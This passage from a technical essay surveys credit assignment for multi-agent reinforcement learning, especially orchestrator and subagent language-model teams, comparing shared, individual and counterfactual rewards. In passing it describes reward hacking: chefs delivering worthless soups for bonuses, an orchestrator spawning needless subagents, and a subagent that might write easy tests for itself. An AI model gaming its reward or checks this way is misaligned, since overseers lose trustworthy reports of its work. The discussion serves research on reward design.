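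Most bonuses that designers add have no such cancelling term, so it matters who gets them. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied a cooking game in which a counter separates two chefs. One chef has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook, and only a three-onion soup earns points. The game has built-in bonuses for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot or picking up a cooked soup. The chefs scored 0 without these bonuses. Their average score was 0.4 when each bonus went to the chef who acted and 65.6 when the chefs shared it equally.

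The bonuses also encouraged useless work. In 150 episodes with bonuses for the acting chef, the chefs delivered 407 soups. None were valid, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write reward functions as short programs. They also gave it measurements of whether each program rewarded useless actions and how it divided credit. In one early revision, penalties for invalid soups stopped the useless work, but the chef agents still scored 0. Adding shared credit for useful ingredients raised the score to 110.7 in a trial run, and a later revision reached 128.7.

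In five new training runs, the final program averaged 87.2. The same model scored 37.3 when it had the same tools but not the measurements, and 65.1 when it revised its programs using only training records. The 22-point advantage over revision from training records alone shrank to 5 points when training lasted twice as long, so the better reward mainly sped up learning. The researchers had to design the measurements separately for each game, and they ran each search only once.

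Urgun and Gungor's clearest evidence comes from changing only who received the credit. When the cook put an ingredient in the pot, the final program gave 4.5 points to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. When they gave all 6 points to the cook instead, the team's total was unchanged, but the average score fell by 67.7 points to 0.4. The supplier stopped passing ingredients, and useful placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

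The division of credit had this effect because each chef learned from its own reward. Under VDN or QMIX, the chefs would have learned from the team's total reward, which was the same in both versions, so moving points from the supplier to the cook would not have changed what they learned.

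## Rewarding language-model subagents

Language models now also work in teams. A main agent, often called an orchestrator, divides a task, such as researching a question or writing a program, among subagents and combines their results. An automatic check or another model then scores the final result. The designer must decide whether to train each subagent on that final score or on the quality of its own part, the same choice a firm faces with its departments.

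### One score for everything the team wrote

Much of the recent work builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The team attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score R with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

A = (R − μ) / σ.

Training then makes everything the agents wrote in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

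Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Each success gets a credit of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In a successful attempt, the subagent that found the answer gets +1.73, but so does one whose report nobody used and one that supplied a wrong figure the main agent happened to correct. A subagent that wrote a sound report in a failed attempt gets −0.58.

Over many attempts, these errors tend to cancel. If the unused subagent behaves the same way in all eight attempts, its credits add up to zero. A habit that lowers the chance of success appears more often in failed attempts, so its average credit is negative. The shared score therefore favours helpful behaviour on average, but learning from it is slow, especially in long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair set-up in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The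 score also does not discourage an unused subagent, whose average credit is zero however much computing time it uses.

### Four ways to score a subagent

Suppose a subagent writes a good report, which a judge scores at 0.9, but the main agent misreads it and gives a wrong final answer. If the team repeatedly finished the task from the same report, it would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the other reports the subagent might have written.

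| Reward | The subagent's score |
|---|---|
| Shared outcome | 0 |
| Its own output | 0.9 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.45 |
| Marginal contribution | +0.2 |

Only the last figure measures what the report did for the team, and it is the hardest to obtain. Zhang (2026) classified 84 works up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Ten used a shared reward, four used individual rewards, and fifteen used a mixture of the two. Only one explicitly estimated what a message contributed by comparing it with alternatives.

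Work from autumn 2026 still covers most of this range. *s³* (2026) gives every action, including private reasoning, the team's credit, and compares whole teams working on the same problem. It weights each team equally so that talkative teams don't dominate training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also uses one collective score, and points out that agents trained on a team reward alone have done as well in StarCraft as agents trained with more elaborate credit methods.

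*IdeaScientist* (2026) instead trains three roles separately (one finds gaps in the research literature, one proposes ideas and one writes the report) and scores each role's output partly by its agreement with material from human-written papers. It then combines the roles under an orchestrator that it doesn't train. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) divides credit more finely. It gives separate rewards for sharing information, requesting it and answering privately, so different parts of one message can receive different credit.

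Other designs combine local and shared signals. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) gives the agent that searches for information its own supervision, while the agents that lead the team and write the answer learn from the outcome. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a judge rates each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A neutral report gets the team's credit unchanged. A helpful report can't receive negative credit when the team fails, and a harmful one can't receive positive credit when the team succeeds.

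### When one average does not suit every agent

Even with a shared outcome, the comparison in GRPO can mislead if some agents take part only in certain attempts. Suppose a team makes five attempts at a question and four succeed, so μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4. The team calls its search agent in only two attempts, when the answer looks doubtful, and one of those fails. The search agent receives credits of +0.5 for the success and −2 for the failure, and it looks like a poor performer because the team calls it for the hard cases.

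*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces μ and σ with each agent's own mean and standard deviation, calculated over the steps in which that agent was active. The search agent's mean is then 0.5 and its credits are +1 and −1. Every agent still learns from the team's outcome, so this is not a unit-level reward. An idle agent in a successful attempt can still get positive credit.

A different baseline should not change what an agent learns on average, for the same reason as in COMA. But it does change the size of the updates. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared update grows roughly in proportion to

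(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are agent k's own mean and standard deviation. For the search agent in the example, this comes to about 2.1, compared with 1 under the agent's own statistics. Occasional very large updates can damage a model before later ones correct them.

They tested the change on a pair of agents that solved and checked mathematics problems, and on a team of three in which a verifier decided whether to call a search agent or an answering agent. The table shows average percent accuracy when each agent trained its own copy of the model.

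| Task and model | One agent | Team, ordinary GRPO | Team, per-agent normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the last row, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to oversized updates. When all three agents shared one model, the same team did not collapse, and ordinary GRPO reached 41.5.

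That one collapse accounts for most of the 15.2% relative improvement that Feng and colleagues report across four search settings. Without the collapsed setting, the improvement is about 4.8%. Per-agent normalization seems useful for protecting against a rare but serious failure, with a smaller benefit otherwise. The repaired 7B team beat a single agent by only 1.7 points.

### Re-running the team from a saved message

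Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure a message's contribution directly with a method called C3. C3 returns the team to the moment before the message, substitutes another that the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish. It does this for several alternatives and compares each one's average score with the average of the others.

In the main C3 experiment, one agent wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and a second wrote the solution. For each problem, C3 drew two plans and four solutions to each plan. If three solutions to the first plan were right and only one to the second, the plans would get credits of +0.5 and −0.5. C3 also compared solutions to the same plan, so each right solution to the first plan would get +0.33 and the wrong one −1. Eight separate attempts would take 16 messages, but C3 gets eight final scores from ten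 messages because it reuses each plan.

Chen and colleagues ran each method five times, starting from Qwen3-4B. With answers limited to 512 tokens, C3 reached 82.8% on 500 mathematics problems. MAGRPO, which gives every message in an attempt the same credit, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO reached 69.3%. On easier school problems, C3 and MAGRPO both scored 93.4%.

C3's advantage over MAPPO was smaller when answers could run to 2,048 tokens. Averaged over four tests, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, based on one trained model per method. Part of the larger gain under the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to fit answers within it. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, about what it would save by writing 10 messages instead of 16.

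Chen and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the credits, which few studies do. They ranked alternative messages using four re-runs per message and compared the ranking with one based on 16 fresh re-runs. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two rankings that were each based on 16 re-runs. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29.

#### Longer chains

The credits were much less reliable in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split the four re-runs of each alternative into two pairs and measured how closely the two pairs' credits for the first agent's messages matched.

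| Team | Agreement between the two halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of two agents | 0.64 |
| Chain of three | 0.16 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
| Chain of five | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten | 0.01 |

The noise about doubled between the shortest chain and the longest, but the main change was a weaker signal. In the chain of ten, the first agent's possible messages hardly differed in their effect on the final score. The published variances imply that each half would need roughly 65 re-runs per message, instead of two, to reach an agreement of 0.5. A designer could reasonably decide that such a message is not worth scoring.

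*COSAC* tested C3 against its own method and reported a much less favourable result for C3. In simple simulated games that allowed every method the same number of interactions, agents trained with C3 learned more slowly than agents trained on a shared reward at every team size from two to ten, because C3's re-runs used up trials that the other methods used for learning. Each group's method won in its own tests, so it remains unclear which is better.

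#### What the team has to save

A re-run gives the right credit only if it starts from the same situation. For agents that communicate only by text, a record of every message is enough. If they use tools, the record must also include what the tools returned, what the agents stored in memory and who acted next. When an agent has edited a file or sent an order to a website, restoring the conversation does not undo the action. Zhang proves that when situations differ in ways the text does not record, text records and scores may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

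### Faster learning or a better team

A method can raise a team's scores during training without changing its final performance, and *COSAC* reports the two separately. To estimate each agent's effect, it fits a statistical model to the scores of ordinary attempts. It then generates possible continuations by later agents and uses the model to predict their scores, so it needs no extra scoring.

In one experiment, four small Qwen3-0.6B agents answered a science question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. All four were trained on the same team reward, a blend of individual correctness and correct consensus. An own-unit weight would instead make each agent's reward depend more on its own answer. The table gives averages over ten questions.

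| Team reward | Training average, shared credit | Training average, COSAC | Final, shared credit | Final, COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Half and half | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness only | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC had the higher average during training in every row, and its lead was larger when the agents had to agree. This fits the idea that separate credit is more useful when one agent's choice affects the value of another's. The final differences are harder to interpret because each method's standard error is about 0.03 to 0.05. The rows can't be compared to find the best blend, because each uses a different standard to measure the team.

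The same paper trained a coding team of four Qwen3-1.7B agents, in which a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked in turn. Only the final program received a score, the share of tests it passed. COSAC raised the average score during training from 0.867 to 0.948, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 61%. But the two methods finished with the same score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC's benefit here was mostly faster learning. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the average gain, and without that task COSAC cut the shortfall by 24%.

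Urgun and Gungor found the same pattern in a foraging game, using small networks instead of language models. Two agents had to pick up each piece of food together. A bonus for approaching the nearest food nearly doubled the average score during training, but the final score was 0.664 with the bonus and 0.704 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The bonus made each agent's progress more visible but weakened coordination, because it rewarded an agent for approaching its own nearest food even when this took the pair further from any food they could reach together.

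### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, avoids part of the credit problem by training only one agent. Its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that learns to create subagents and give them tasks, while the subagents stay fixed. The report explains that whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents worked well. Keeping them fixed also means the orchestrator doesn't have to adjust to subagents that are changing at the same time.

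The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_performance.

The first part of the reward is a bonus for creating subagents, because an orchestrator trained on results alone may settle into doing everything itself. The report calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum. With only this bonus, the orchestrator can raise its reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so the second part rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part scores the final result.

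Both bonuses shrink to zero during training because they could otherwise keep distorting the orchestrator's choices. If parallel work lowered the chance of success from 70% to 60% but earned a bonus of 0.2, the orchestrator would choose it. The schedule resembles that of the simulated firm that did best on fully connected landscapes, which started decentralized and later became integrated. In both cases, temporarily departing from the overall objective helps the organization leave a poor position. But Moonshot's report doesn't compare this schedule with training on results alone, so it doesn't establish how much the bonuses helped.

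#### Time and quality

Moonshot limits "critical steps" instead of total steps. At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Three searches that take 6, 5 and 4 steps would take one agent 15 steps. With three subagents and one step to assign the work, the count is 1 + 6 = 7. Adding an unnecessary fourth subagent with a short task leaves the count at 7, while splitting the longest search into two of 3 steps each lowers it to 6, because the longest search then takes 5. The split reduces the waiting time but not the total amount of computing.

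On a test that requires gathering many facts from the web, the team reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The saving grew as the required accuracy rose. The quality of the results improved too:

| Test | One agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find answers) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

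The gain on BrowseComp probably comes more from memory than from cooperation. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and each subagent starts with that space empty. A single agent that discarded old material when it ran out of room scored 74.9, which is 3.5 points below the score with subagents.

Running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided repeated work and needless waiting.

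However, fixed subagents never learn to write the kind of report their orchestrator needs. *From Delegation to Coordination* also warns of a mismatch if the designer later uses the newly trained model in both roles, since the orchestrator learned to work with the old model in the subagent role. It therefore trains the orchestrator and subagents together, which again raises the question of how to reward the subagents.

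### Two subagents and one interface

Suppose an orchestrator asks two subagents to build an online shop. Subagent A writes the code that looks up a product's price, and subagent B writes the checkout. A's code returns prices in cents, so an item that costs $4.99 comes back as 499, but B's code reads that number as dollars. Both subagents' tests pass, because A tests its code against a list of prices in cents and B tests the checkout with made-up prices in dollars. The finished shop then charges the customer $499 for the $4.99 item.

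Suppose the complete program passes all of its tests if both use cents, but only 80% if both use dollars, because of rounding errors.

| A uses | B uses | A's own tests | B's own tests | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Dollars | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Cents | Dollars | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Dollars | Cents | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cents | Cents | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Subagents learn nothing about this choice from a reward based on each one's own tests, because every attempt gets the same score. The judge in *From Delegation to Coordination* could cause a similar problem if it found both pieces of code helpful. Neither subagent would then be penalized for the failure, so neither would learn to match the other.

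A shared reward gives them a reason to match, but they may match on the wrong unit. If B uses cents in a share b of attempts, A's expected reward is b for using cents and 0.8 × (1 − b) for using dollars, so cents is the better choice for A only when b is above 44%. If both start by using dollars most of the time, training leads them to settle on dollars, the local peak at 80%. Rewarding A for its marginal contribution, calculated with B's code held fixed, would lead to the same result with less noise.

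The result can differ if B reads A's code before starting. C3 would let B write new code in response to each alternative version of A's code, so A's credit would include the effect of B's response. If B followed A's switch to cents more than 80% of the time, A would get more credit for switching than for not switching. Re-running the later agents can therefore move a team off a local peak where it would stay if each agent's work were judged with the others' work fixed.

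The statistical approach in COSAC needs some care in such cases. Its simplest form splits the team's score into a sum, as VDN does. The paper tested this form on a game in which two agents scored only if their choices matched in a particular way, much like the choice of units here. The agents learned more slowly with it than with a shared reward (a shortfall of 0.144 against 0.104). Adding a separate effect for each pair of choices to the model reduced the shortfall to 0.084.

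An easier solution is to have the orchestrator choose the unit and write "all prices are in cents" into both assignments. The subagents' remaining decisions then don't affect each other, and each subagent's own tests become a good guide, provided they check the stated unit. This changes how the work is divided instead of the reward. It requires the orchestrator to know which decisions interact, so at least the orchestrator has to learn from the result of the whole program.

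No language-model experiment described here tests this situation directly. COSAC's coding agents take turns revising one program, and subagents that search for separate facts depend on one another much less than the two halves of a shop do. Moonshot's results are therefore better evidence for dividing work that separates easily than for keeping the parts coherent when it doesn't.

### How subagents differ from departments

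A designer can restart a team of models from a saved message as often as the budget allows, so marginal contributions are far easier to measure than in a firm. But most of the experiments above used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with a checkable answer. Re-running a large team through several hours of work would cost much more.

Subagents need not free-ride as people do either, because a designer can give every agent the full team score. Dividing the score would not affect GRPO anyway. If each of ten agents received a tenth of R, R − μ and σ would both be ten times smaller, so their ratio A would be the same. Subagents can still be idle, but the reason is that noise hides their effect on the score, not that work is unpleasant.

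A designer can bring the problem back by penalizing computing time. Suppose a search incurs a penalty of 0.05 and raises the expected team score by 0.2. A subagent that receives the full score minus its own penalties gains 0.15 by searching. If it receives a tenth of the score but the full penalty, it loses 0.03 and learns not to search. Penalties of some kind are becoming common. According to *Avalon-M1*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a delay penalty and a collaboration bonus to its team's reward, and *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) includes a reward for efficiency.

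The warning about narrow measures applies at least as strongly to models as to Continental's staff. Over thousands of attempts, a learning algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, even if that means creating needless subagents or, in Urgun and Gungor's cooking game, delivering worthless soups. A subagent that writes its own tests could likewise learn to write easy ones.

Unlike departments, two copies of one model probably share many habits, so both may choose cents without discussing it, which helps coherence. They may also share blind spots and try fewer different solutions. When all the roles use one set of weights, training the search agent also changes the answering agent. The collapse in Feng and colleagues' experiment happened only with separate models, so sharing weights may have prevented it, but one case is not enough to show that it generally does.
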